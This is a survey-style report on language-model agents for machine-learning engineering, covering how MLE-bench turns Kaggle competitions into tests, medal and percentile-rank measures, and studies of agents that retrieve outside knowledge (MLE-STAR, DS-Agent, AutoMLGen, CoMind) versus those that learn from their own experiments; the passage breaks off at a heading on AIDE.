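# Search-based and learning-based AI agents for machine-learning work, and what competition benchmarks show about them

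## Machine-learning tasks, Kaggle benchmarks and the two kinds of agent

An AI agent for machine-learning work is a large language model inside a program that lets it read files, write and run code, and read the output. The language model is the agent's *backbone model* and the program around it is the *harness*. These agents now take on whole machine-learning projects without human help. They inspect a dataset, train a predictive model on it, revise the training code and submit predictions. Developers have tried to improve them in two ways. Some let the agent look up information, such as the winning code from a similar contest or a recent paper on a technique it needs. Others have it run more experiments and learn more from the results. Most of the evidence on how well either approach works comes from testing agents on past competitions from Kaggle, a website that hosts data-science contests.

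### One task from start to finish

*MLExpert* (Du, Shi and colleagues, 2026) defines a machine-learning engineering task as a description, a dataset and an evaluation metric. A candidate solution *y* is a complete program, from data cleaning to final predictions, and *S*(*y*) is its score under the metric, with the sign chosen so that higher is better. The agent must find a program with a high *S*(*y*) before its time runs out, without access to *S*, because the labels behind that score stay hidden. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the usual coding benchmarks, which check a function or a patch against tests. A machine-learning program has no such test to pass, so the agent can only estimate how good its program is, and an estimate may take hours of training.

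Jin and colleagues work through an example, a Kaggle competition on moderating Reddit. The agent first reads the competition description. The task is to build a classifier that predicts whether a comment broke a particular rule. Each of the 2,029 training rows holds a comment, the text of a rule, the forum's name, two positive and two negative examples for the rule, and the label. The metric is AUC, the chance that the classifier ranks a random rule-breaking comment above a random harmless one. The organisers compute it for each rule and then average the results. The most important detail in the description is that the test data include rules that never occur in the training data.

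The agent then writes a program that turns every text into a vector with an off-the-shelf language model, measures how close the comment lies to the rule and to each example, counts the web links in the comment, and feeds these numbers to logistic regression, a simple classifier. To judge the result, the program sets aside all the rows for one rule, trains on the other rules, predicts the rows it set aside, and repeats this for every rule. This is the clever part of the solution, because a random split would have put comments about the same rule in both the training and validation data, which is an easier test than the one the organisers grade. Finally, the program retrains on all the labelled rows, predicts the test rows and writes the predictions to a file.

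Agents usually keep revising a program after the first version that runs. *AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) describes an early agent of the same name from the company Weco AI. The agent can draft a new program, debug one that crashed using the error log, or improve one that works. Each improvement is a single change, such as a different optimiser, so that any movement in the score has one obvious cause. After each run, the harness records the program and its score, then chooses which candidate program to revise next, a step called *solution search*. AIDE chooses by a fixed rule that usually favours the best program so far. In the harness that Du and colleagues built, the backbone model decides whether to continue, go back or change direction.

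### Training, validation and test data

In such a task, a model learns from labelled *training data*. The agent holds back some labelled examples as *validation data* and compares its candidates by their scores on these examples, called *validation scores*. The agent also has the inputs of the *test data*, but not the labels, and is judged by its *test score*, which is its score on this data.

Two sets of held-back labels are necessary, one for choosing a program and one for testing it, because a program's score on the set used to choose it is likely to be too high. Suppose an agent tries a hundred programs and keeps the one with the highest validation score. The winner will be good, but it will probably also be lucky on those particular rows, and the luck does not carry over to new ones. If *h*(*y*) is the validation score of candidate *y*, the agent submits the candidate with the highest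 *h* and is judged on that candidate's test score *S*, though another candidate may have a higher *S*. The *selection gap* is the difference in *S* between the agent's best candidate and the one it chose, and it is zero only when the chosen candidate also has the highest *S*.

A careful harness therefore splits the labelled data further. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent from Meta, uses 80 percent of the labelled data for training, 10 percent for the scores that steer the solution search, and the last 10 percent only for picking the final program once the search is over. The agent sees only the training labels. Many earlier agents made their own validation split, reported their own score, and used the same rows to steer the search and pick the final program. A bug in the validation code could then make a poor program look like the best one.

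### How MLE-bench turns old competitions into a test

Anthony Goldbloom and Ben Hamner founded Kaggle in 2010. *Kaggle Chronicles* (Bönisch and Losaria, 2025) describes how entrants compete within a time limit for the best score on a metric fixed in advance, and can win medals, recognition and prize money. A finished competition seems well suited to testing an agent because it already has a clear question, a dataset, a scoring method and the scores of hundreds or thousands of humans.

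Most work on these agents uses MLE-bench, a benchmark OpenAI released in 2024. To build it, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) began with 5,673 finished competitions, dropped those that community members had organised, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. A competition qualified if its description was complete enough to work from, a local program could compute its metric, its training and test data came from the same distribution, and its answer fitted in a simple table of predictions. They ended with 75 competitions, plus seven more for developers to tune their agents on. The competitions range from sorting toxic comments to finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls, and their original prizes totalled $1,948,016.

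Each of the 75 tasks has four parts: the description from the competition's website, the data, a grading program, and a saved copy of the human leaderboard. The data needed the most reworking. Kaggle often keeps the test labels secret even after a competition closes, so Chan and colleagues made new test sets from the old training data. They normally took a tenth of it, but used a different share where a tenth made little sense. For example, a competition to clean up scans of stained documents had only 144 labelled images, so they used a fifth of them for testing. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists the resulting split as 115 training images and 29 test images. It also lists a competition on tabular data with 800,000 training rows and 100,000 test rows. Both competitions count equally towards an agent's overall result, though one odd image among 29 can shift a score far more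 than one odd row among 100,000.

The grading program scores the agent's predictions on the new test set and finds where that score would have ranked on the saved leaderboard. Kaggle competitions often have two leaderboards, a public one that entrants see during the contest and a private one that determines the final ranking. Chan and colleagues use the private one because human entrants sometimes tune their programs to the public scores.

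The comparison with humans is therefore approximate. The agent trains on less data than the original entrants had, is scored on a different test set, and uses newer tools than anyone had in, say, 2013. Chan and colleagues checked that the organisers' sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets, and they expect the scores to be comparable on average. In later conference slides, they write more bluntly that comparisons with the human baselines "are not apples-to-apples".

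In the standard MLE-bench set-up, an agent has 24 hours per competition on one machine with a single mid-range graphics processor. It can check the format of its submission file as often as it likes, but the checker gives no score, so the agent has only its own validation score to guide it. Human entrants in many competitions can send up to five submissions a day to the public leaderboard and see a score for each. The rules also forbid agents from writing in predictions from memory without training a model, and from viewing other people's solutions to the competition online. The ban on viewing solutions directly affects agents that look things up, because a winning solution to the target competition is the most useful page they could find.

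MLE-bench sets default hardware and running time, which developers may change if they report the change. Chan and colleagues also ask developers to disclose internet access and any competition solutions in the agent's prompts. Two medal rates from MLE-bench may therefore describe quite different tests. Comparison is harder still because backbone models may have seen the competitions in training and some of the tasks are faulty.

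Chan and colleagues also sorted the tasks into three tiers by how long an experienced engineer would need to produce a sensible solution, excluding the time taken to train models. The low tier (under two hours) has 22 tasks, the medium tier (two to ten hours) has 38, and the high tier (over ten hours) has 15. A sensible solution may fall well short of a medal. For a low-tier competition on spotting cacti in aerial photographs, *MLZero* (2025) lists cut-offs of 1.0000 for bronze, silver and gold, so any medal requires a perfect score, even though an experienced engineer could build a decent image classifier in under two hours.

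The 22 low-tier tasks form MLE-bench Lite, which exists because the full benchmark requires so much computing time and storage. One attempt at all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 hours on a graphics processor, and the datasets fill 3.3 terabytes, compared with 158 gigabytes for Lite. Many papers report only Lite results, which are weak evidence of performance on the medium and high tiers and are not comparable with results on all 75 tasks. Hambardzumyan and colleagues use a different selection of 30 tasks, with five low, 20 medium and five high.

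### Medals and percentile rank

MLE-bench awards medals using Kaggle's thresholds, which depend on how many teams took part. It applies them to every competition, including those for which Kaggle gave no medals.

| Teams in the competition | Gold goes to | Silver reaches down to | Bronze reaches down to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | the best tenth | the best fifth | the best 40% |
| 100 to 249 | the first 10 places | the best fifth | the best 40% |
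| 250 to 999 | the first 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams | 50th place | 100th place |
| 1,000 or more | the first 10 places, plus one for every 500 teams | the best 5% | the best tenth |

The main measure is the *medal rate*, the share of competitions in which the agent's test score would have earned at least a bronze medal. Because an agent's results vary from run to run, researchers usually have it attempt every competition at least three times and average the results. Medals are hard for people to win. In October 2024, Chan and colleagues found that only nine people had ever won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions, even with years to do so.

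Many recent papers add a second measure, the percentile rank. Hambardzumyan and colleagues define it as

P = (N − R)/(N − 1) × 100,

where N is the number of entries on the leaderboard and R is the agent's rank, with 1 as the best. First place gives 100 and last place gives 0.

In a competition with 1,000 teams, ranks 1 to 12 earn gold, 13 to 50 silver and 51 to 100 bronze. An agent at rank 100 has a percentile rank of 900/999 × 100, or 90.1, and earns bronze. An agent at rank 101 has 899/999 × 100, or 90.0, and earns no medal. The medal rate counts the first agent as a success and treats the second the same as an agent that came last, although the two are only a tenth of a percentile point apart.

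The two measures can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose one agent finishes 100th and 900th in two such competitions, and another finishes 101st in both. The first has a medal rate of 50 percent and a mean percentile rank of about 50, while the second has a medal rate of zero and a mean percentile rank of 90. Hambardzumyan and colleagues prefer percentile rank because it reflects progress between medal thresholds and does not turn small random differences near a threshold into whole medals. *MLE-World* (2026) makes the same choice and gives an example of what medals can hide. Twelve of its 17 tasks never produced a gold medal for any of its agents, while a single task with a small leaderboard produced more than half of all the golds.

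The percentile rank needed for a bronze medal also varies between competitions. With 250 teams, rank 100 earns bronze, although its percentile rank is only 60.2.

Percentile rank also has a weakness, which *MLE-World* acknowledges. When many teams have nearly the same score, a small gain in score can raise the percentile a lot. In a competition on rewriting English text as it would be spoken, an accuracy of 0.964 is at the 6th percentile and 0.990 is at the 47th. Close scores affect medals too. For the toxic-comment competition, *MLZero* gives cut-offs of 0.9864 for bronze and 0.9874 for gold, with the median team at 0.9808. People using these classifiers probably wouldn't notice the difference between bronze and gold. Both percentile rank and medals measure how an agent compares with past entrants, not how useful its model is.

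When MLE-bench came out, the best combination was OpenAI's o1-preview model in the AIDE harness, which won medals in 16.9 percent of competitions. By early 2026 the best systems had passed 60 percent, according to Jin and colleagues. A comparison of harnesses from the same 2024 experiments is still useful. Chan and colleagues ran one backbone model, GPT-4o, in three harnesses. It won medals in 8.7 percent of competitions with AIDE, which Weco AI had built for Kaggle-style tasks, 4.4 percent with OpenHands and 0.8 percent with MLAB, both general-purpose harnesses. Part of the reason was that OpenHands and MLAB often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, while AIDE kept asking the model for improvements until it ran out of time or attempts. A medal rate therefore always belongs to a backbone model and a harness together, and a change in either can be mistaken for progress in the other.

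### Two questions that sort the agents

Agents differ in where they get information that their backbone model did not learn in training. A *search-based agent* gets this information mainly from outside sources, such as web pages, public code, papers or other people's winning solutions. A *learning-based agent* gets it mainly from the results of its own experiments, such as scores, error logs and training times.

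The agent in *MLE-STAR* (2025) begins a task by retrieving four candidate models from the web. *ScienceFlow* (2026) explains that agents look things up because, on their own, they rely too heavily on familiar and outdated models. Other search-based agents, such as DS-Agent, use a knowledge base that their developers compiled before the task. AIDE looks nothing up, and during a task it gets new information only from running programs and seeing how they score.

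Agents also differ in what they keep after a task ends. AIDE keeps nothing and starts the next task with an empty record. Some agents have *cross-task memory*, written lessons that the harness puts into the agent's context on later tasks. Agent K accumulates a memory of its past runs, and ML-Master 2.0 keeps a store that its developers call "prior wisdom". In a third group, training changes the backbone model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Du and colleagues train their model this way, with a reward after each experiment that depends on whether the program ran, reached a medal threshold and beat the previous attempt.

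An agent can keep knowledge from one task to the next without having learned it from its own runs. DS-Agent's knowledge base persists across tasks, as Agent K's memory does, but its contents come from other people's work, so DS-Agent is a search-based agent. Jin and colleagues likewise distinguish external knowledge from what they call self-improvement across tasks. They also describe AIBuildAI-2, a system that combines the two by adding lessons from its own runs to an external knowledge base.

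In the literature, "search" very often means solution search, which doesn't involve looking anything up. Jiang and colleagues describe AIDE's trial and error as a tree search, Hambardzumyan and colleagues write of search throughout, and *ScienceFlow* has a category of "search- and evolution-driven agents" that explore possible programs. In the title of *MLE-STAR*, however, "search" refers to the web. This report counts solution search as interaction with the task because its information comes from running programs, so an agent that relies on it is learning-based, whatever its developers call it.

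"Learning" causes the opposite problem, since some authors use the word only for changes to the weights. In *ML-Agent*, Liu, Chai and colleagues (2025) call their agent learning-based because reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, changed its backbone model. They class AIDE and nearly all other agents as "prompt-based", including those that reuse past experience, because the underlying model is never trained on that experience. This usage reflects a real difference, which *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) describes in terms of reward. In reinforcement learning, a reward changes the model durably, while in solution search it guides the work on one problem and is then discarded. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) observes that agents typically work with unchanged weights.

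However, the narrow sense of "learning" would put AIDE, which works entirely from its own results, in the same class as an agent that copies a method from a web page. The broader sense separates them, and we can still draw the distinction that Liu and colleagues care about by asking what persists.

Few agents are purely search-based or purely learning-based. After its web search, the MLE-STAR agent experiments with its program, removing parts to measure what each contributes and using the results to refine it. Practically every search-based agent also runs its code before submitting it. The label therefore depends on where an agent's gain mainly comes from. Determining that requires switching off the retrieval or the feedback from experiments and measuring how much performance drops, because a description of the agent's design is not enough.

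## Agents that look up outside knowledge

Some search-based agents query the web at the start of a task, others consult notes their developers prepared in advance, and one reads the public discussion of the competition it has entered. These agents have outscored AIDE, but developers usually changed several parts of the agent at once, so it is hard to tell how much the outside knowledge contributed.

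### Why retrieval helps

When agents choose outdated methods on their own, it is because the backbone model tends to propose the methods that appeared most often in its training data. *MLE-STAR* reports that language models suggested logistic regression for the toxic-comment competition, a task that calls for a model of text. For image classification, AIDE mostly chose ResNet, a neural network from 2015, while the MLE-STAR agent mostly chose newer networks such as EfficientNet and ViT. The MLE-STAR agent won medals in 37 percent of the image competitions, compared with 26 percent for AIDE.

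The backbone model may fail to suggest the newer network even if its training data described it, or it may name the network but not write correct code to call the library. MLE-STAR therefore retrieves example code along with each suggestion.

Retrieval also reduces the number of experiments an agent needs to run. In tests by Jin and colleagues, an agent running on DeepSeek-V4-Flash tried an average of 2.5 to 4 candidate programs per run on an image-matching task, and one running on the stronger GPT-6.1-Sol tried 9 to 13. An agent cannot rediscover in a dozen attempts what hundreds of competing teams learned over weeks or months, but winning teams often report which validation split they could trust, which model worked and which problem nearly ruined their entry. Some of these problems never show up in an agent's own validation score, so more experiments of the same kind would not reveal them.

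Guo, Deng and colleagues (2024) explain in *DS-Agent* why they did not train the knowledge into the backbone model instead. Every training example requires running a whole machine-learning program to see how well it performs. Updating a large model also takes a lot of computation, whereas adding a new write-up to a folder takes almost none.

### How MLE-STAR works

MLE-STAR, from Google Cloud and the Korean university KAIST, begins with a Google search. Its backbone language model uses the task description to find four suitable models and notes a short description and example code for each. The agent then writes a complete program for each model, runs it and records its validation score *h*.

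Next, the agent tries to merge the four programs. It starts from the one with the highest *h* and adds the second best, usually by averaging the two sets of predictions. If *h* does not fall, it keeps the merged program and tries to add the third. It stops at the first merge that lowers *h*.

The agent now has a working program and must decide which part to improve. It writes a script that changes or switches off parts of the program one at a time, a procedure called an *ablation study*. In an example from Kaggle's Spaceship Titanic competition, the full program had a validation accuracy of 0.8196. Accuracy fell to 0.8102 without the step that rescales numbers and to 0.7886 without the step that turns categories into numeric columns. Removing the step that fills in missing values did not change accuracy. The category step mattered most, so the agent should improve that block of code next.

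For the chosen block, the backbone model proposes a plan, rewrites the block and measures *h* for the whole program. It does this four times, considering the earlier plans and their scores before proposing each new one. The agent keeps the best version if it beats the current program, then runs a new ablation study and moves to another block. After four rounds, it has tried up to 16 rewrites.

The ablation study is a sensible but imperfect guide to which block to improve. It measures how much worse the program performs without a block, which may differ from how much a better block could improve it. An essential block may already be as good as it can get. The largest gains did come in the early rounds, which *MLE-STAR* attributes to the ablation studies, but most methods of repeated improvement make their easiest gains first.

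The agent runs this whole process twice in parallel and then combines the two resulting programs. Over five rounds, the backbone model proposes ways to combine them, such as a weighted average with weights tuned on validation data, and receives each proposal's score before making the next. The combination with the highest *h* becomes the final program.

The agent runs several checks as it works, including one that repairs programs that crash and one that looks for data the program has ignored. In a competition to predict the properties of materials, the agent had loaded the main table but skipped the files describing each material's geometry. Using those files cut the error from 0.0591 to 0.0559.

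A third check looks for programs that let validation or test data influence training. *MLE-STAR* calls this "data leakage", meaning a fault in the program, not finding a competition's answers online. In a Spaceship Titanic run without the check, the agent built input features from the label it was meant to predict. Validation accuracy rose from 0.8188 to 0.8677, so an agent that trusted its validation score would have counted this as its best improvement. Test accuracy fell from 0.8033 to 0.7343, because the test data have no labels to build features from.

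### What MLE-STAR's results can show

On the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite, with both agents using Gemini-2.0-Flash as the backbone model, MLE-STAR had a medal rate of 43.9 percent (standard error 6.2 points) and AIDE had a rate of 25.8 percent (standard error 5.4 points). MLE-STAR also took less time per task on average, 14.1 hours compared with 15.4 for AIDE, so extra running time does not explain the difference.

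With Gemini-2.5-Pro, MLE-STAR reached 63.6 percent. The paper compares this with 25.8 percent for AIDE on a weaker model, so the gap of about 38 points includes the effect of the model as well as the agent. Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) later ran AIDE on Gemini-2.5-Pro in *MARS* and measured 36.4 percent on the same 22 competitions. The hardware differed, but the resulting gap of about 27 points is a fairer estimate of what the MLE-STAR harness added to that model.

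MLE-STAR's ablations give more evidence about ensembling than about search. Without combining finished programs, the medal rate was 37.9 percent, still 12 points above AIDE. Picking the program with the best validation score gave 42.4 percent. Simply averaging the programs' predictions gave 43.9 percent, as did five rounds of combinations that the backbone model devised, although the model's combinations won more golds (30.3 percent against 25.8).

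*MLE-STAR* lacks the ablation that matters most here, a version of the agent with web search switched off and everything else unchanged. The agent differs from AIDE in its search, targeted rewriting and checks, and any of these could account for much of the 12-point difference. The newer image networks suggest that the search helped, but they don't show how much.

### Knowledge bases prepared in advance

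Web search results can change from month to month, which makes experiments hard to repeat. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026), a set of 26 engineering tasks, therefore gives every agent the same snapshot of the web, dated 1 October 2026. Other developers avoid the problem by compiling the knowledge themselves.

DS-Agent, an early example, uses *case-based reasoning*, an older AI method that solves a problem by adapting the solution to a similar one. Guo and colleagues collected winning teams' reports and high-scoring public code from recent Kaggle competitions on text, tables and time series. They trimmed each report to its main ideas, had GPT-3.5 summarise the code in words, and used each report or summary as a case.

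For a new task τ, the agent compares the task description with every case *c*:

sim(τ, *c*) = cos(E(τ), E(*c*)),

where E turns a text into a vector and the cosine is close to 1 when two vectors point in nearly the same direction. The agent takes the most similar cases, and the backbone model ranks them by how useful they look. The agent adapts the top case into a plan, writes and debugs the program, runs it and logs the result. It then ranks the cases again in light of that result, so a disappointing run can bring a different case to the top. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model retrieves some text and writes an answer from it, has no such feedback.

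When a program does better than before, DS-Agent stores it as a new case, which gives the agent a simple form of memory across tasks. According to Guo and colleagues, the agent measures improvement using predictions on the test set. This is a flaw because the test labels can then influence which cases it keeps.

In a cheaper second stage, the agent retrieves the most similar solution from its store and adapts it in one attempt. Guo and colleagues tried this on 18 new tasks. With GPT-4, 99 percent of the attempts produced a working model, against 60 percent for the best competing method. Each GPT-4 run cost about 13 cents. With Mixtral, a much weaker open model, the share rose from 6 to 31 percent. Editing a working program is evidently easier for a weak model than writing one. However, this measure counts any program that works, even if its predictions are poor.

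The store also limits what the agent can do. *MLE-STAR* notes that the published version of DS-Agent has no cases for audio or image classification, and that people must collect new cases by hand. With the same backbone model, MLE-STAR beat DS-Agent on all four tabular tasks tested. On one of them, predicting the cost of media campaigns, AutoGluon had a lower error (0.2707) than both MLE-STAR (0.2911) and DS-Agent (0.2964). AutoGluon is a conventional automated machine-learning tool that uses no language model and looks nothing up.

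*AutoMLGen* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2025) organises its knowledge base by the kind of decision it supports. One part describes models suited to each field, another covers data preparation, and a third collects competition tricks such as averaging predictions over altered copies of each test image. The agent sees the advice on models only when it drafts a new program, and may ignore it. It sees the other two parts when it revises a working program.

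Unlike *MLE-STAR*, *AutoMLGen* includes a test of the knowledge base alone. The agent won medals in 40.9 percent of the Lite competitions without it and 50.0 percent with it, a difference of two medals in a single run on 22 competitions. Letting the agent also reuse ideas from its own earlier programs added four more medals, for a rate of about 68 percent. Over three runs, the same complete agent averaged 62.1 percent on Lite, so luck alone can move the result by more than half of what the knowledge base seemed to add. On all 75 competitions, the complete agent had a medal rate of 36.4 percent in 12 hours, half the standard time. Because more of its gain came from reusing its own ideas than from the knowledge base, AutoMLGen looks more like a learning-based agent that also looks up outside knowledge.

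Retrieval had a similarly modest effect in another agent. *KompeteAI* (Kulibaba, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that searches Kaggle solutions and research papers whenever it runs short of ideas, but has no access to solutions to the competition it is working on. Switching retrieval off lowered its score from 47.6 to 45.1 percent on older competitions. On 11 competitions from 2024 and 2025, the share of human entrants it beat fell from 14 to 11.6 percent. The two drops are almost equal in percentage points, but Kulibaba and colleagues stress that the second is larger in proportion, and conclude that outside ideas matter more on recent problems. Both drops are smaller than those from removing either of the other two components they tested.

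### CoMind and the Kaggle community

While a Kaggle competition is running, human entrants post ideas, warnings and complete notebooks of code, and many teams start from the best public notebook. In *CoMind*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave an agent the same material. For the 75 competitions of MLE-bench, they gathered 12,951 discussions and 15,733 notebooks published before the deadline, with details such as votes and public scores.

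The resulting agent, CoMind, divides the work among several copies of a backbone model with different instructions. One selects promising notebooks, and another rates them for novelty, feasibility, effectiveness and efficiency. A third proposes new ideas, taking its earlier ideas into account. Four coding agents then build programs in parallel. A separate evaluator holds the validation labels, so the coding agents cannot score their own programs. CoMind adds its successful programs to the collection as if it had posted them, then repeats the cycle.

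This is a different kind of retrieval from DS-Agent's, because the posts concern the very competition that the agent is trying to win. A Kaggle entrant has such posts, but a company with a new dataset does not. CoMind's results are therefore good evidence about entering Kaggle competitions and weaker evidence about new problems. (The section "How answers leak into a competition score" takes up what happens when an agent can read the winning solution itself.)

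CoMind, using o4-mini, won medals in 27 of the 75 past competitions, or 36 percent. Neo, the best earlier system in the comparison, averaged 34.2 percent, which is between one and two fewer competitions. Li and colleagues took Neo's figure from the public leaderboard, so it did not come from a run with the same community posts.

Li and colleagues also entered CoMind in eight competitions that were still open. Unlike with old competitions, no winning solution yet existed for the agent to find or for the backbone model to have memorised. The last column below applies MLE-bench's medal thresholds to the ranks they report.

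| Live competition | Rank | Teams | Top | Medal by MLE-bench's thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground S5E9 | 4 | 1,966 | 0.2% | gold |
| Impostor Hunt | 26 | 1,037 | 2.5% | silver |
| RSNA Aneurysm | 35 | 788 | 4.4% | silver |
| MABe Behavior | 3 | 51 | 5.9% | gold |
| China Real Estate | 43 | 437 | 9.8% | silver |
| ARIEL 2025 | 90 | 827 | 10.9% | bronze |
| Diamond Price | 8 | 67 | 11.9% | silver |
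| DIG4BIO Raman TL | 22 | 167 | 13.2% | silver |

On average, CoMind ranked above 92.6 percent of the human entrants, and all eight ranks would have earned a medal. That is well above the 36 percent medal rate on past competitions, but the eight contests were unfinished and rivals could still improve. CoMind also began with the best public notebooks. It beat the best of them in five of the eight competitions, and in the other three, submitting that notebook unchanged would have done at least as well.

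In its most informative experiment, *CoMind* gives AIDE the same posts. On 20 Lite competitions, plain AIDE beat 51.2 percent of human entrants on average. A version that could retrieve discussions and notebooks beat 51.0 percent, and a version that received one popular notebook for each new draft beat 46.9 percent. CoMind beat 66.8 percent. Access to community knowledge did not raise AIDE's average on this measure, although Li and colleagues report that both versions did better than plain AIDE on most other measures.

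The effect of retrieval varied widely by kind of task. With retrieval, AIDE rose from 48 to 69 percent on tabular tasks but fell from 61 to 34 percent on text classification. The paper does not explain the fall. One possible reason is that popular notebooks for text tasks use large models, which were hard to train within the limits of five hours per run and one hour per execution. CoMind itself did worse on some tasks for that reason.

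### A controlled test with held-out competitions

Jin and colleagues tested the effect of outside knowledge separately from the effect of the agent. They kept one agent fixed, changed only the notes it received, and excluded notes from the test competitions.

Jin and colleagues used descriptions of 160 Kaggle competitions from 2020 or later to group them into 12 domains, such as medical images, finance and time series. They held out one competition from each domain as a target and used the other 148 as sources of knowledge. A later contest may build on a target, so using it as a source could reveal parts of the target's solution. The second AI Mathematical Olympiad competition on Kaggle, for example, builds on the first, and one of its top notebooks reuses code from the first competition's winner. Jin and colleagues therefore allowed a source only if the target could not have influenced it.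 Earlier editions of a recurring contest could stay, since a real entrant could study them too.

A separate AI agent, running on GPT-5.6-Sol-Pro, read the winning teams' write-ups and notebooks for the 148 sources. It could follow links, but a list of 1,985 blocked address patterns kept it away from pages about the targets. From this reading it wrote three types of notes, which Jin and colleagues call insights:

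- 148 *competition insights*, each on the decisions that set one competition's winners apart
- 12 *domain insights*, each on the practices that recur across a domain
- 16 *improvement insights*, which pair a problem that teams ran into with the fix that worked, condensed from 1,068 individual cases.

Each piece of advice gives a condition, an action and a reason, so the agent can skip it when the condition does not hold. Writing all the notes cost $903.

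The agent under test received the notes for its target's domain and all 16 improvement insights. In the *upfront* version, its instructions contained the full text of them all. In the *on-demand* version, its instructions contained the full domain insight but only a name and a one-line description of each competition and improvement insight, and the agent could open the full text of any of these. The agent had no web access. It ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash with up to 12 hours and 250 steps per run, and attempted each of the 12 targets six times under every condition.

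Scores from different competitions use different metrics, so Jin and colleagues put them on a common scale. If *x* is a run's test score, *L* the worst score on that task and *U* the best, the normalized score is

N = (*x* − *L*)/(*U* − *L*).

For each task, they took *L* and *U* from the 18 runs that had no notes, all notes on demand or all notes upfront. They then averaged *N* over the six runs and the 12 tasks.

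| Notes given to the agent | Normalized test score | Tasks with a higher mean | Tasks with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.302 | – | – |
| All three types, on demand | 0.676 | 12 | 11 |
| All three types, upfront | 0.673 | 11 | 10 |
| Domain insights only | 0.595 | 12 | 2 |
| Competition insights only | 0.608 | 11 | 4 |
| Improvement insights only | 0.611 | 11 | 0 |

(The last column allows for the fact that testing 12 tasks at once raises the chance of a false positive.)

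The rise from 0.302 to 0.676 is an increase of 123.9 percent, but this percentage is easy to misread because the scale depends on the best and worst runs in the study. Suppose the runs on a task score between 70 and 80, with an average of 73 without notes and 77 with them. The normalized scores are 0.3 and 0.7, an increase of 133 percent. If one unlucky run had scored 50, and we ignore its small effect on the averages, the normalized scores would be 0.77 and 0.90. The increase would then be 17 percent, even though the agent was no better or worse than before.

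The study's actual scores show the same effect. On Image Matching 2025, a competition on matching photographs of the same scene, the average score rose from 21.1 without notes to 35.2 with notes on demand. That is a gain of two thirds in the competition's own metric but 680.8 percent on the normalized scale, because the runs without notes were close to the worst score. The consistency of the result is more persuasive than its size. With notes on demand, the average rose on all 12 tasks, and on 11 the difference was too large to attribute to chance.

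### Which notes mattered

Jin and colleagues call the three types of notes complementary because the agent did best with all of them. The types also overlap heavily, since any one alone produced about 80 percent of the gain from all three. Much of what the agent needed seems to have been general advice that appears in some form in every set.

On-demand and upfront delivery performed almost equally well, but the on-demand agent opened a note in only 19 of its 72 runs. Most of its gain must therefore have come from the domain insight and the one-line descriptions, which it saw in every run. On-demand delivery added only 7.7 percent to the text that the backbone model had to read, compared with 25.2 percent for upfront delivery.

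Jin and colleagues repeated the test on two tasks with GPT-6.1-Sol, which opened notes in all 12 of its on-demand runs. Its average score on Image Matching 2025 rose from 42.8 to 52.0, passing the gold-medal threshold of 43.34. On the other task, POG Series S01E01, the gain was too small to be significant, and neither backbone model reached the median human score even with notes.

Some of the gain may come from extra effort rather than from the content of the notes. With notes on demand, the agent wrote more than three times as much reasoning and worked for 292 minutes per task instead of 228. The study did not include a condition with equally long notes on irrelevant subjects, which would have helped to separate the two effects.

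### The energy forecast

One of the 12 targets shows how a note from an unrelated field can help. The task is to forecast how much electricity Estonian customers with solar panels will produce and consume each hour. The score is the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome. During testing, the competition's software releases the data day by day, with electricity readings and customer records arriving two days late.

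Without notes, the agent wrote a program that relied on average readings up to two hours before each forecast and on customer records from the same day. Both were in the historical training data, so the program did very well in validation, with an error of 29.24. In the test, neither arrived in time, so the program filled the gaps with zeros and its error was 234.15.

The four source competitions in this domain dealt with COVID-19 cases, retail sales and the density of small businesses in US counties. None involved energy, but the notes drawn from them advised the agent to use only past values at least as old as the forecasting delay, to match outside data to the date they actually became available, and to adjust a rate when its denominator changes over time.

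In a run where the agent received all the notes upfront, it applied each of these. It used only readings at least 48 hours old and joined customer records with a two-day delay. It predicted production per unit of installed solar capacity, then multiplied by the current capacity, which had been growing. The validation error was 31.91, slightly worse than before, and the test error was 57.12.

An agent choosing between these two programs by validation score would have picked the one with four times the test error. More experiments would not have helped as long as the agent judged them by the same faulty validation. It needed a warning from someone else that the validation was wrong. The example was typical of this task. Over six runs each, the average test error was 228 without notes and 64.8 with them, and the worst run with notes beat the best run without.

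### Does retrieval merely copy answers?

An agent that looks up outside knowledge could win a medal by submitting a version of someone else's winning program, so developers have checked their agents' code for signs of copying. In *MLE-STAR*, Gemini-2.5-Pro compared the agent's final programs with top Kaggle discussions, in 75 pairs from seven competitions, and judged every program sufficiently novel. Chen and colleagues ran plagiarism software on the medal-winning programs of their agent MARS, which Jin and colleagues list among the agents that search the web. No program was more than 60 percent similar to a top public notebook.

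These checks can catch copied text, but they are much less able to catch copied decisions, which are often the valuable part in a competition. An agent that reads which network and validation split won the contest can write new code that uses both and pass either check.

The held-out design gives stronger evidence that the agent was not just copying solutions, because the notes contained nothing from the target competitions and the agent could not search for it online. Any gain from the notes therefore came from other people's work on other problems. The energy forecast is the clearest case, since the notes contained no solutions to energy problems.

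The design leaves some room for doubt because the backbone model may have seen the target's solutions in training, and because some sources were very similar to their targets. Jin and colleagues argue that any such exposure affects every condition equally, but a well-aimed hint might also help a model recall something it would otherwise have missed. When the agent opened a note for Image Matching 2025, the task with the largest gain, it was typically the one on Image Matching 2024. Studying the previous year's winners is fair practice, but it requires much less transfer than applying lessons from retail sales to solar panels. The only task without a significant gain was POG Series S01E01, which came from the group of competitions that fitted no domain. One task is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the idea that retrieved knowledge helps most when someone has already solved a similar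 problem.

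## Agents that improve by running experiments within one task

An agent that has no useful notes from similar problems can still learn from its own runs. It writes a program, runs it, checks the score and decides what to try next. This loop is fairly easy to build. Finding the best program is harder because the agent relies on a validation score, and after many attempts the program with the highest score may not be the best one.

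### The loop in AIDE

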